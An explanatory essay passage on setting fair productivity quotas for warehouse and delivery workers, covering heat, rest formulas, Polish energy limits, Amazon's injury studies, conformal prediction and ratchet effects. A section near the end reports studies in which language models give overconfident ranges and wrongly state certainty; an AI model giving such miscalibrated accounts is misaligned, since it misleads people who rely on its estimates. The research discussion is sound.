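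This was sensible because the software could not have predicted from past data how long a delivery would take that week. It also meant riders did not have to prove that a roadblock had delayed them. But the dates of a summit are known in advance and a conveyor failure usually comes without warning, so a warehouse needs a rule that suspends the quota automatically, for instance whenever most people on a line fall behind at once.

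A rule that suspends penalties in bad conditions needs a threshold, and people working in conditions just short of it get no relief. If a platform waives penalties when rain reaches 10 millimetres an hour, a rider who is late in rain of 9 millimetres an hour faces the full penalty. Suspension therefore works best alongside an adjustment that grows as conditions worsen.

Riders can still lose earnings when their lateness is excused. A rider who normally completes 30 orders a day and manages only 20 in blocked streets loses a third of his income from deliveries, even if none of the 20 counts as late. Meituan's measures for the Shenzhen summit also included income protection. If a platform stops taking orders in a storm, as Meituan suggested in 2020, riders are safer but earn nothing.

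### Results so far

The best figures come from the Suzhou police. Compared with an equal period before the launch, in nearly a month after it riders' red-light violations in the urban area fell by 27.5% and crashes involving riders fell by 12.4%. Suzhou's riders had more than 6,800 crashes in the first half of 2026, so a real reduction of that size would be important.

These figures do not show that the pause caused the fall. A change in weather, orders or policing affects crashes across a whole city at once. One month on each side is also a very small sample. The pilot covered only about 1,100 junctions at first, while the police figures covered the whole urban area. Suzhou had also planned a points scheme for safe riding and compulsory rest as part of the same package.

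The police could have run a better test by comparing Suzhou with Wuxi during the 17 days when only Suzhou had the system.

Another widely quoted figure, a 20.9% fall in red-light running, has even weaker support. IT之家 reports it for the pilot area, but 紫牛新闻 attributes it to the manager of a single delivery station, who was describing that station.

There is almost no evidence on lateness or pay. Meituan said after two weeks that most customers had noticed no difference and that some riders were taking more orders, but gave no numbers. It could easily publish the share of late orders before and after the change, at junctions with and without live data.

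### How heat lowers output

Sensors can time a red light because it stops the rider completely. Heat only slows people down, so an employer has to predict its effect, and the software needs an estimate of how output changes with temperature to do that.

A 2025 report by the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization, *Climate change and workplace heat stress*, estimates that output falls by 2 to 3% for each degree above 20°C in wet-bulb globe temperature. This measure combines heat with humidity, sun and wind, and is usually lower than the reading on an ordinary thermometer.

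On those figures, the hypothetical pickers who average 100 units an hour would average 85 to 90 at 25 degrees on this scale and 70 to 80 at 30 degrees. At 25 degrees, the average picker would be at or below a quota of 90. The ILO's list allows at most 10% extra time for heat and humidity, which lowers a target by about 9%, enough to offset a rise of only three to five degrees.

The estimate is an average over many kinds of work, and a straight line is a simplification. Someone who carries boxes in the sun will slow down sooner than someone who sits and sorts letters. An employer could start with the 2 to 3% and correct it using its own records, if those records include hot days.

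If a warehouse enforced the same quota on hot days as on cool ones, its records show the output of people who feared a warning, some of whom may have worked harder than was safe. A model trained on those records will predict what people did in the heat, which could be well above what they can do without harm. Collecting more of the same data would not fix this. Physiology offers a limit that does not depend on the employer's data.

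### How much rest heavier work needs

The British ergonomist K. F. H. Murrell proposed a formula in 1965 for the rest that physical work requires. Ghosh, in *Physiological Significance of Rest Allowences*, a review for Indian industry, gives it as

R = T × (W − S) ÷ (W − BM)

where R is the rest in minutes, T the length of the shift, W the energy the work uses per minute, S the rate a person can sustain all day, and BM the rate at rest. Ghosh gives S as 5 kilocalories a minute for men and 4 for women, and BM as 1.7 and 1.4.

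The formula follows from one requirement, that the average over the shift must not exceed S. A person works for T − R minutes at W and rests for R minutes at BM, so W × (T − R) + BM × R = S × T. Solving this for R gives the formula. In an eight-hour shift the results are:

| Energy used by the work (kcal a minute) | Rest needed, men (minutes) | Rest needed, women (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
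| 5 | 0 | 133 |
| 6 | 112 | 209 |
| 7 | 181 | 257 |

The formula requires no extra rest below the limit. Above it, each additional kilocalorie a minute adds rest equal to about 30% of a man's working time, while the ILO's list allows at most 22% for the use of force.

The formula also implies a maximum output. Suppose that a man uses the same energy to fill a box at any speed, and that at 90 boxes an hour he uses 5 kilocalories a minute. He fills 720 boxes in eight hours. At 120 boxes an hour he uses 6.1 kilocalories a minute and needs 120 minutes of rest, so he works for six hours and again fills 720. Working faster gives him more rest but does not increase his output. He could meet a target of 800 only by using more energy than he can sustain.

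The formula is very crude because it uses one constant for all men and another for all women. Ghosh cites studies suggesting that people can work for eight hours at about 30 to 40% of their maximum oxygen uptake. Work that burns 5 kilocalories a minute uses about a litre of oxygen a minute. That is a third of the capacity of a man who can take in at most three litres a minute, but half the capacity of a man who can take in only two. The job will exhaust the second man, although the formula gives him no extra rest.

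Holding something still tires muscles in a different way, because a tensed muscle restricts its own blood supply. The German physiologist Walter Rohmert measured how long people could hold a given force and found that the time falls steeply as the force rises. At half of a person's maximum strength it is about one minute. His 1973 rule for rest, as a multiple of the holding time, is

18 × (t ÷ T)^1.4 × (f − 0.15)^0.5

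where t is the holding time, T the longest time the person could hold that force, and f the force as a share of maximum strength. At 30% of maximum strength, T is about 2.5 minutes. A worker who holds a box for 30 seconds at that force needs about 22 seconds of rest, and one who holds it for a minute needs nearly two minutes. Doubling the hold multiplies the rest by more than five, so a single percentage cannot be right for both.

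Scan records don't show how heavy a load was relative to the worker's strength, or how long she held it. Delivery platforms use hours worked as a simpler substitute for fatigue. Suzhou's rules, according to 紫牛新闻's *全国首创！苏州新规为外卖骑手“松绑”* (2026), make riders rest after four hours of continuous work and log off after 12. A limit on hours is easy to enforce, but it is the same for a rider who spent the morning climbing stairs in a heatwave and one who rode between office lobbies in spring. It can also conflict with the credit for red lights. A Beijing rider who wanted to earn more asked Meituan whether the extra minutes would count towards his fatigue limit.

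### Poland's limit on energy

Polish law limits the energy a person may use at work rather than the number of items. A regulation on physical work allows at most 8,400 kilojoules a shift for men and 5,000 for women, not counting what the body uses at rest. For occasional work it also sets limits of 30 and 20 kilojoules a minute. With Ghosh's constants, Murrell's formula would allow about 6,600 kilojoules above the resting level for men and 5,200 for women in eight hours. The Polish limit for women is close to the formula's estimate, and the limit for men is well above it.

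In spring 2018 the labour inspectorate made 12 unannounced inspections at four Amazon warehouses in Poland. Inspectors calculated how much energy selected workers used by measuring how much air they breathed. They took seven to 12 samples from each person at different times of an ordinary shift, outside the peak season. Eleven workers exceeded the limit for energy use. The five women used between 8,709 and 12,754 kilojoules, and the six men between 8,676 and 14,452. The inspectorate ordered Amazon to move all 11 to other workstations immediately.

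People doing the same job used very different amounts of energy. Of two men at the shipping station, one used 9,207 kilojoules and the other 14,452. The man with the heaviest burden was 63, but the man with the next heaviest was 42, so age does not explain everything. With only 11 people, the effect of age can't be separated from the effects of size, fitness and the work each person happened to get that day.

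Long shifts probably contributed. Miszczynski's *Draining Bodies without Care* describes ten-hour shifts in Amazon's Polish warehouses, with two paid 15-minute breaks and one unpaid 30-minute break. Spread over ten hours, 14,452 kilojoules is about 24 a minute, below the legal limit of 30 for occasional work by men, so a check on the pace alone could have missed the problem. By Murrell's formula, a man whose work uses 6 kilocalories a minute needs about 140 minutes of rest in ten hours, but the breaks total 60.

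In Miszczynski's 114 interviews at two of the warehouses, workers described "energy crashes" and relying on caffeine and short naps to get through a shift. Everyone worked to the same parameters, except that men and women had different lifting limits. He recruited people through Facebook groups for Amazon staff and through their colleagues, so the interviews may overrepresent those with a grievance. The inspectors' measurements do not have that weakness because they chose workstations at random.

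Amazon went to court, arguing that measuring each employee would be an excessive burden and would force it to reorganise the whole process. It presented calculations from a private laboratory that found no one over the limit. The laboratory had used ready-made charts of the energy each movement takes and applied the results to 1,000 workers. The judges objected that this method ignored the pace and intensity of the work, and they doubted that the person tested, a 22-year-old woman 182 centimetres tall, was representative.

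Poland's Supreme Administrative Court rejected Amazon's final appeals in 2022. The courts applied the limit to each worker, so a safe average is no defence if one packer exceeds it. Software that sets one rate for a whole department cannot comply unless that rate keeps the person who finds the work hardest within the limit, or managers adjust the work for individuals.

### Amazon's own studies of pace and injury

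Amazon has also investigated whether its pace of work injures people. In December 2024 the US Senate's health and labour committee, chaired by Bernie Sanders, published a report based partly on the company's internal documents.

During the pandemic, Amazon temporarily gave workers more time off and stopped disciplining those who missed their rate. An internal study, Project Soteria, linked both policies to fewer injuries and recommended keeping them, but managers declined. Another, Project Elderwand, concluded that pickers should make no more than 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift. Amazon workers reported a rate for new hires that comes to over 2,000 picks in such a shift.

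Amazon said the report was wrong and its evidence was selective and out of date. It also said that a second internal team had reviewed the Soteria study and judged its methods and findings invalid.

Injury records support the internal studies but are not conclusive. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of US unions, calculated from Amazon's filings that in 2022 the company employed 36% of American warehouse workers and accounted for 53% of the industry's serious injuries, which makes its serious injury rate about twice that of other warehouses. The coalition also found higher rates at Amazon's sites with robots than at those without, and blamed the faster pace. However, both comparisons are between different kinds of work, and picking small items by hand all day might cause more injuries at any pace.

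Amazon's objection to Soteria could be right. The pandemic changed staffing, distancing and the mix of goods in the same months that the discipline policy changed, and any of these could have affected injuries. The company could test this by suspending discipline for missed rates at randomly chosen sites and comparing injuries there with injuries at the other sites.

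## Setting a target from a range instead of an average

Adjusting for heat or red lights moves the middle of a forecast up or down. Output still varies from shift to shift, so an employer also has to decide how far below the middle to set the quota. The hypothetical pickers average 100 units an hour. A picker of average ability would fall short on half her shifts with a quota of 100 and on one in five with a quota of 90.

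The employer can instead choose the share of shifts on which an average picker should meet the target, then set the target to match. If that share is 95%, the employer needs a lower limit with 95% coverage, meaning that 95% of results actually meet or exceed it. Such a limit is one end of a prediction interval, a range meant to contain a stated share of future individual results. A range for the average differs because it narrows as records accumulate, while single shifts vary as much as before.

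An average picker's output varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 11.7 units, because days differ and so does luck. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average, so the quota is

100 − 1.645 × 11.7 = 80.8

or about 81 units an hour.

The employer has to choose the 95% level, because statistics cannot determine how many misses are acceptable. An employer who accepted a miss on one shift in five could keep the quota of 90, while one who accepted only one in 100 would need a quota of 73. Even at 95%, a picker who works 240 shifts a year will miss about 12 times because of bad days and bad luck alone, so a single miss is weak evidence about her effort.

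The employer must also choose whose shifts the 95% refers to, because pickers differ from each other as well.

| Whose shifts | Standard deviation | Quota they meet on 95% of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| A picker of average ability | 11.7 | 81 |
| A picker chosen at random | 14.1 | 77 |
| A picker whose usual rate is 92 | 11.7 | 73 |

With a quota of 81, the picker whose usual rate is 92 misses it on about 17% of her shifts, even though she doesn't slack on any of them.

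### What more records can fix

The quota of 81 is based on the employer knowing the true average. An employer who observed 20 pickers on the same five days has only an estimate, with a standard error of 4.9 units. Adding the variance of that estimate, about 24, to the variance between shifts, 136, gives a total of 160. The standard deviation rises to 12.6 and the quota falls to about 79.

More records shrink only the second part, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. They call the variation that remains aleatoric. With 50 days of records instead of five, the quota rises to 80.5, and with unlimited records it would be 80.8.

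Five days are also too few to judge reliably how much days differ. If the standard deviation between five observed days is 10 units, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 6 to 29. The usual correction for small samples replaces 1.645 with about 1.9, which lowers the quota to 76. If the employer is honest about what it does not know, a short study therefore lowers the quota by about five units.

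The variation a condition causes is irremovable only while nobody measures the condition. If the employer can measure how good or bad each day is, and knows the effect on output, the only variation left is noise with a standard deviation of 6. The limit on an ordinary day is then 100 − 1.645 × 6, or about 90. On a day when conditions lower expected output by 10 units, it is about 80.

| Day | Misses with a fixed quota of 81 | Quota if the employer measures the day's condition | Misses with that quota |
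|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units better than usual | almost none | 100 | 5% |
| Ordinary | under 0.1% | 90 | 5% |
| 10 units worse | 7% | 80 | 5% |
| 20 units worse | 57% | 70 | 5% |

The average picker misses the quota on 5% of shifts whether or not the system measures conditions, but measuring them makes the quota nine units higher on a typical day. So an employer who wants a tighter target has a reason to buy thermometers and log stoppages. Measuring only temperature gives part of the benefit. If temperature accounts for half of the variance between days, the quota on an ordinary day is about 85.

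The fixed quota of 81 meets the employer's requirement over the year but fails badly on some days. About nine in ten of the average picker's misses fall on the worst sixth of days. On the six or so days a year that are at least 20 units worse than usual, she is more likely to miss the quota than meet it.

Measuring the day's conditions accounts for one source of variation but not for differences between people, so the picker whose usual rate is 92 would miss the tighter quota of 90 on 37% of ordinary days. To give her the same protection, the employer would have to set the quota at 82 on an ordinary day, which is still better for the employer than the 73 it would need without measuring.

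### Quantile regression

Real output rarely follows a bell curve. A conveyor failure can halve a shift's output, but hardly anything can double it, so bad shifts tend to fall further from the average than good ones.

Ordinary regression fits a formula for the average result under given conditions. Quantile regression, as *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) describes it, estimates a chosen quantile instead, such as the output that 5% of shifts fall short of. It needs no bell curve. The trick is an uneven penalty for errors:

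- a shift above the limit costs 0.05 points for each unit of distance
- a shift below the limit costs 0.95 points for each unit of distance

The software tries different limits and keeps the one with the fewest total points. Raising the limit by one unit saves 0.05 points on each shift above it and adds 0.95 points on each shift below it. If 50 of 1,000 shifts under the same conditions lie below the limit, raising it saves 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 points and adds 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 points. Moving the limit either way then doesn't lower the total, so the software keeps this limit, which 95% of the shifts meet.

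With several inputs, the software does the same for a whole formula, such as a starting level plus adjustments for temperature and walking distance. If heat makes output more erratic as well as lower, the limit can then fall faster than the average in hot weather.

A weakness of this method is that the limit depends on the worst shifts, which are few. The 50 lowest results out of 1,000 may come from a handful of bad days. The method converges on the right share only as the number of records grows indefinitely. With a few months of data, a limit meant to have 5% of new shifts below it might have 8%, and the fitted formula would not show this.

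### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects a model by checking it on records not used to build it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction, for a range with two ends, but a quota needs only the lower end. Suppose the warehouse has one randomly chosen shift from each of 198 days.

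1. Divide the shifts at random into 99 for fitting and 99 for calibration.
2. Use the first 99 to build any model that predicts output.
3. For each calibration shift, subtract the actual output from the prediction. A picker who made 85 units when the model predicted 100 has a shortfall of 15. One who made 104 has a shortfall of −4.
4. Put the shortfalls in order, smallest first, and take number 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95, which is the fifth largest. Suppose it is 23.
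5. Set the quota for a new shift at the prediction minus 23. If the model predicts 100, the quota is 77.

If the new shift comes from the same mix as the calibration shifts, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the cut-off only if it takes one of the last five places, so the chance of this is 5%. This is true even if the model is poor, because its large shortfalls lower the quota enough that 95% of shifts still meet it.

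The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the warehouse might have drawn. For any one set of 99 shifts, the true share is typically within about two points of 95%.

The argument requires the shifts to be exchangeable, which means the new shift could just as well have been any of the old ones. Twenty pickers working through the same heatwave break this condition. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, adapted the method to grouped records, with pupils in classrooms as their example. Applied to shifts, their version gives every calibration day the same total weight, however many people worked, and gives that same weight to the day that has not happened yet. K calibration days together get a weight of K ÷ (K + 1), and a 95% limit exists only if that is at least 0.95. So the employer needs at least 19 calibration days, in addition to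 the days used to build the model.

With exactly 19 days, the cut-off is the largest shortfall anyone had on any of those days. With fewer, the formula gives an infinitely low limit, which amounts to no quota. The employer who watched 20 pickers for five days has 100 shifts, enough to get a number from the ordinary method. The grouped method would not give one, which is right because the employer has seen only five days.

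*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) combines quantile regression with split conformal prediction. The software fits a quantile limit, measures how far each calibration shift fell below its limit, and then moves all the limits by the amount that ranks at the 95% mark. If quantile regression puts the limit at 90 for light goods and 70 for heavy ones, and the correction is 2 units, the quotas become 88 and 68. Split conformal prediction alone would subtract the same margin from both averages. If output varies more with heavy goods, that margin would be too small for them and larger than needed for light ones.

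### Good coverage overall, poor coverage in a storm

All these guarantees hold on average over all shifts. To show why this can be a problem, Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

Ideally, a limit would hold for 95% of shifts under each exact combination of conditions. Statisticians have proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee this with ranges narrow enough to be useful, because output might drop suddenly at a combination missing from the records. Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases.

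A crude way to meet this requirement is to set the quota so that only 0.5% of all shifts miss it. Then, even if all the misses fall in the same tenth of shifts, only 5% of the shifts in that tenth miss the quota. For the average picker, this lowers the quota from 81 to 70. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better when the group can be any group.

The range can be narrower if the employer names the groups in advance. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a method that covers every group on a finite list, even when the groups overlap. The list could include hot afternoons, a particular site and old scanners. In the method of *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025), quadrupling the number of records per group roughly halves the remaining error.

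An employer can group shifts only by what it records, so any method gives two shifts with identical records the same quota. If one picker worked beside a broken conveyor and another did not, and no record shows the difference, the employer can allow for the conveyor only by lowering the quota for both.

Ranges can be fairly reliable overall but much less reliable for one group of cases. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, used AI weather forecasts to predict power cuts in American counties, to help utilities decide where to send repair crews. They built 90% ranges with conformalized quantile regression, calibrated them on 2023 and checked them on 2024. The ranges contained 86.1% of the results overall, close to the intended 90%, but only 58.4% in floods and 47.6% in tropical cyclones.

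The mix of weather had changed between the calibration year and the test year. The calibration year had 448 records of power cuts from tropical cyclones and no major landfall on the US mainland. The test year had 1,783, including those from hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton. A warehouse that calibrates its quota in a mild summer has the same problem when a hot one follows.

Calibrating separately for each kind of weather raised coverage in cyclones to 79.2% and widened the ranges by 11% on average. Golkar and colleagues call this a diagnosis rather than a usable method, because officials classify the storms only afterwards. A warehouse could apply it more easily, because a thermometer gives the temperature during the shift.

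Sometimes the conditions are familiar and only their mix changes. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles this by reweighting the calibration records to match the new mix. A warehouse that goes from 10% night shifts to 40% could give its night records more weight, if it has any.

### Auditing a target

An audit compares the intended share of shifts that miss the target with the actual share, for each group of shifts. Suppose 40 pickers work 250 days and miss the target on 500 of their 10,000 shifts, exactly the intended 5%. If 324 of those misses fell on the 30 hottest days, the miss rate was 27% on those days and 2% on the rest, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rate.

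Temperature, hour of the shift, site and equipment are the obvious groups to start with. The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the results, because at the usual 5% significance level, about two out of 40 groups with nothing wrong will look bad by chance. Combinations matter too, because a target can pass for hot days, late hours and old scanners separately and still fail for the last two hours of a hot day with an old scanner. Three temperature bands, four parts of the shift, three sites and two kinds of scanner make 72 combinations, so most will have too few days of data for a firm answer.

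The number of hot days also matters more than the number of shifts when estimating the miss rate in heat. Thirty hot days are enough for a usable estimate, but three are too few, however many people worked.

The audit needs records that were not used to set the quota. When Golkar and colleagues added the year they had used to build their model to the calibration set, coverage fell from 86.1% to 79.1%. A model's errors are smaller on records it was fitted to, so the ranges came out too narrow. For the same reason, an employer who audits a quota on the months used to set it will overestimate its accuracy.

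A model can also look more accurate than it is if it is tested with information that was not available when it set the target. If the software issues targets at 6 a.m. using a weather forecast, the auditor must test them with that forecast, not with the temperature the building later reached. Golkar and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of mistake in forecasts of power cuts. One group of inputs, which included recent rainfall, looked far more useful than it was when they used values from the time of the power cut. Using values from the time of the forecast cut that group's measured skill by 42 to 53%.

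An auditor should group shifts by predicted output, not actual output, because shifts with low actual output include many misses in any warehouse. Golkar and colleagues sorted their cases by predicted severity and found that coverage fell from 90% in the mildest tenth to 75% in the most severe, so their ranges were least reliable for the events that mattered most. For a quota, the equivalent check is whether misses are more common on shifts where the software predicted low output.

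Grouping results by date is useful even if nobody measured the day's conditions. If 100 pickers have a target that suits the day, about five will miss it, and it is rare for more than 12 to miss. If 40 miss it, the model probably lacks a condition that affected them that day. The audit can't identify the condition, but someone can ask what happened.

### Conditions the model has never seen

A model trained on winter records has no basis for setting a target at 33 degrees, and conformal calibration on the same records does not provide one. Software can at least detect such cases by checking whether today's inputs fall within the range of past inputs and whether enough past days resemble today. The calibration minimum of 19 days is a natural threshold for "enough", since fewer similar days cannot support a 95% limit.

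One option for the employer is to widen the range using knowledge from elsewhere. Suppose the hottest day in the records was 26 degrees on the wet-bulb scale that the World Health Organization uses for heat, the model's lower limit for that temperature is 84 units, and today is 30 degrees. The organization estimates that output falls 2 to 3% per degree, so it could be up to 12% lower today, and the employer would set the target at about 74. No theorem guarantees 95% coverage for that target, which depends on the outside estimate being right for this kind of work.

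Falling back on a default target is simpler. The default could be an engineer's standard with its allowances, and workers can learn it in advance. But a default computed from ordinary days is too strict for the conditions that trigger it. An employer can reduce that risk by using the lowest of several candidate targets, as Meituan does when it gives its riders the longest of several time estimates.

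The last option is to set no target until the records exist. The warehouse still logs output on those days, so it gradually collects what it needs. A warehouse with 30 hot days a year needs most of a summer to record 19. These records also show how people work when they do not fear a warning. Slow work on those days must carry no penalty, or managers will apply an unstated quota, as they did at the site in Rubin's cases where the contract banned work standards.

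Managers may dislike the gap and be tempted to fill it with a guess from a language model.

### Ranges from language models

Language models readily give a range for almost any quantity, but in earlier tests those ranges were far too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, to the nearest power of ten. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer in 63% of cases, and its 99% ranges did so in 64%.

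Larger models did better but still fell short. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about numbers in the news. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, managed 61.5%. This coverage was mostly above 80% for quantities between 1 and 10 and mostly below 65% for quantities over 100,000. When the prompt did not name a confidence level, coverage for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 68.2%.

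The best result so far comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the published plans of experiments and asked for 80% ranges for the results, which came out after the models' training data ended. Five of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave ranges that contained 74.7% to 82.9% of the results, statistically indistinguishable from 80%. The oldest, GPT-5.1, clearly fell short at 65.3%. Errors also tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so the width helped show which questions were hard.

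So a recent model can give well-calibrated ranges, at least on average and on some kinds of question. In the two 2026 tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 fell about 16 points short on the news questions and at most about five points short on the economics questions. Good calibration in one field therefore doesn't guarantee it in another, and none of these tests covered how much a warehouse picker can do in an hour.

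The closest experiment tested how well agents predict their own speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long they would need for each of 222 computer tasks and then timed them. The forecasts were wrong by a typical factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were too long. An agent that also overestimated how long people need would set lenient targets, but errors about its own runtime are weak evidence that it would do so. In a preliminary part of the study, two agents estimated that a skilled professional would need three to four times as long as they would, but the study did not time any professionals to check.

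The employer's own records probably matter more than the choice of model. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, asked six models to estimate averages from data on salaries, company funding and health, and to state how sure they were. On average, a model's answer was about as useful as five real data points, and its confidence had little to do with its accuracy. The models tested are now old, so newer ones may do better. But combining a model's estimate with a few real records usually gave a better answer than the records alone. This suggests that a language model could supply a starting guess for a new warehouse, which the first weeks of records would then correct.

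Conformal prediction works on such guesses too, because the proof doesn't depend on where a range comes from. Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions with known answers to correct the models' ranges, and the corrected ranges contained the right answer to 500 new questions at close to the stated rate. An employer could do the same with past shifts, but would still need shifts from at least 19 separate days.

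How a model is asked to answer affects whether it admits that it has too little to go on. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports tests of one model on questions whose answers were uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of cases when it had to give its confidence as a number, 27% when it could abstain, and 14% when it answered in words. Although this is only one model, there is little downside to acting on the result. Software that asks an agent for a target should let the agent decline to set one, and should not rely on the agent's confidence score to decide whether the target is safe to use.

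### Do lenient targets invite slack?

Employers will object that a quota of 81 lets people who could make 100 slow down to 81. If everybody did, the warehouse would lose 19% of its output.

The quota is the level below which a worker faces consequences, but the employer can publish other numbers too. The warehouse can also announce that pickers average 100 on an ordinary day, or pay a bonus above some level, as the American steel plants did. Hoxie found that generous tasks needed little close supervision, which is evidence against the fear that many workers would coast, although the finding is more than a century old.

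A lower quota can also separate slacking from bad luck better than a higher one. Suppose an average picker eases off and picks 10 fewer units an hour than she could.

| Quota | Misses when she works normally | Misses when she eases off |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 90 | 20% | 50% |
| Fixed at 81 | 5% | 22% |
| Adjusted for each day's condition, 90 on an ordinary day | 5% | 50% |

A worker who eases off misses a fixed quota of 90 two and a half times as often as one working normally, and a fixed quota of 81 more than four times as often. A miss at 81 is therefore better evidence of easing off, but misses are rarer, so a manager needs more shifts to see the pattern. The adjusted quota catches a worker who eases off as often as the fixed 90 does, and wrongly flags a normal worker only a quarter as often. It also reduces slack on good days, when there is most of it. When conditions are 10 units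 better than usual, a fixed quota of 81 is 29 units below what an average picker would make, while the adjusted quota is 10 below.

A manager cannot tell from these counts whether a picker is easing off or is just slower. Someone whose usual rate is 90 produces exactly the same pattern of misses while working as hard as she can, so the manager has to look at something other than the quota to find out.

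Whether people would slow down to 81 depends on the workplace. An employer can find out by randomly assigning the lower quota to some sites and comparing their output and injuries with those at the other sites. The same kind of comparison would settle the argument over Amazon's Soteria study. If output barely falls at the sites with the lower quota, the stricter quota was mostly adding warnings and little output.

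## How targets rise when people meet them

A quota changes the output records the employer will use to set the next quota. Some workers speed up to avoid a warning, others slow down to keep the quota from rising, and the slowest leave. If software treats the resulting output as a neutral measure of how fast people can work, the target can rise because people met it, which is called a ratchet.

Amazon bases targets on employees' past results in at least two countries. According to *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024* (Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues, 2024), Amazon UK told a member of the British Parliament in 2023 that a site's targets depend on the average rate at which its employees processed items over the previous four weeks. In Poland, the company sets a quota for each task once a month. Its software ranks everybody's results from the preceding period and uses the 10th percentile, which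 the slowest tenth fall below, according to *Automated Processing of Data on Work Performance and Employee Evaluation* (Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak, 2023). Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak have both worked at Amazon's Poznań warehouse and now represent its employees in court for a union, so they know the system well but are not neutral.

The Polish quota is a peer-relative target, meaning that it depends on what co-workers achieved.

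### Six months of a rolling percentile

Suppose again that the pickers' usual rates average 100 units an hour, with a standard deviation of 8 between people. Each month the employer sets the target at the 10th percentile of those rates. Everyone below it leaves, and the employer hires replacements who vary as much as the original staff did. No individual gets faster or slower.

| Month | Target | Average of the workforce | New hires whose usual rate is below the target |
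|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 92.7 | 101.4 | 18% |
| 3 | 94.6 | 102.3 | 25% |
| 4 | 96.0 | 103.1 | 31% |
| 5 | 97.1 | 103.7 | 36% |
| 6 | 98.0 | 104.2 | 40% |

By the ninth month, half of all new hires miss the target, though nine in ten could have met the one set at the start. The target keeps rising because only some of the replacements are slower than the old cut-off, so fewer than 10% of the workforce are below it and the new 10th percentile is higher. A target based on the site's average, as in Britain, would also rise.

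The example exaggerates how fast the target rises, since Amazon's Polish system recommends dismissal only after several bad weeks, and some of those weeks are due to luck. People also leave for reasons unrelated to pace. If a tenth of the remaining pickers left for such reasons every month, the target would level out, but only at about 100.5, which more than half of new hires would usually miss.

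A target can also rise when nobody leaves. Output varies, so workers have to aim above the target to be safe. Suppose everyone who would otherwise finish less than 3% above it works just hard enough to reach that level. The next target, set at the new 10th percentile, is then 3% higher, and they have to do it again. Twelve rounds would raise the target by 43%. People could not keep that up, so at some point the slowest would start leaving, as in the first example.

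Workers on temporary contracts have a particular reason to work fast. For its report, the research project Fairwork assembled a narrative from interviews with 22 workers. In it, a packer who had failed to get his contract extended worked out that he needed a high rate to become permanent, and he now hits the target without trying. Fairwork concludes that people striving for permanent jobs raised the expected pace for everybody.

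Amazon rejects this explanation. It told the researchers that a new rate is "simply an outcome of an improved process" and not a challenge that forces people to work harder. That must be true of some increases. One worker's rate went from about 70 items an hour at a manual warehouse to at least 180 at a site where robots bring the shelves to the worker. But an average rises whether people get better equipment or skip their breaks, so a higher average does not show which happened. The Polish union reported in 2017 that some quotas had grown by 40% in a year, and Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak say that quotas can rise without any technical improvement.

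### Why people hold back

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, wrote that economic planners almost always use current performance to set future targets. An enterprise that does well today has to weigh its higher reward against the harder target it will get tomorrow.

A bonus scheme shows how much this can matter. Suppose a picker earns $10 a month for each unit an hour by which her average exceeds the target, and every month the employer moves the target halfway towards her latest average. If she makes one extra unit an hour in January only, the sequence is as follows:

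1. In January she earns $10 more.
2. Her February target is half a unit higher, which costs her $5.
3. Her March target is still a quarter of a unit higher, which costs her $2.50.
4. The later losses keep halving, and all of them together come to $10.

The $10 she earned for her extra work is an advance on her future pay. Someone who leaves at the end of January keeps all of it, so the scheme mainly rewards effort from people who don't expect to stay.

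Workers with a quota and no bonus have even less reason to exceed the target. Amazon's Polish policy allows praise for workers who pass 120% of their quota, but Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak say such praise is rare.

When a target is set at a percentile of the group's speed, one picker among 1,000 hardly changes it. Working faster protects her from a warning, but it also helps raise the target for everyone. Holding back to keep the target down therefore works only if most of the group does it, and that takes some kind of agreement.

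Factory workers limited their output long before there were scanners. Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, documented the practice among workers without a union. According to Franke (1978), researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago found that informal groups could regulate and slow the pace of work, and a later observation of men wiring telephone equipment confirmed it. Roy, in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), reported that machine operators in a shop that paid by the piece limited production "day in and day out". Keeping to an agreed ceiling, the "bogey", was only one of several ways they did this.

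Cheon and Erickson cite the sociologist Michael Burawoy's account of factory workers who made a game of beating their quotas, partly because winning relieved the boredom.

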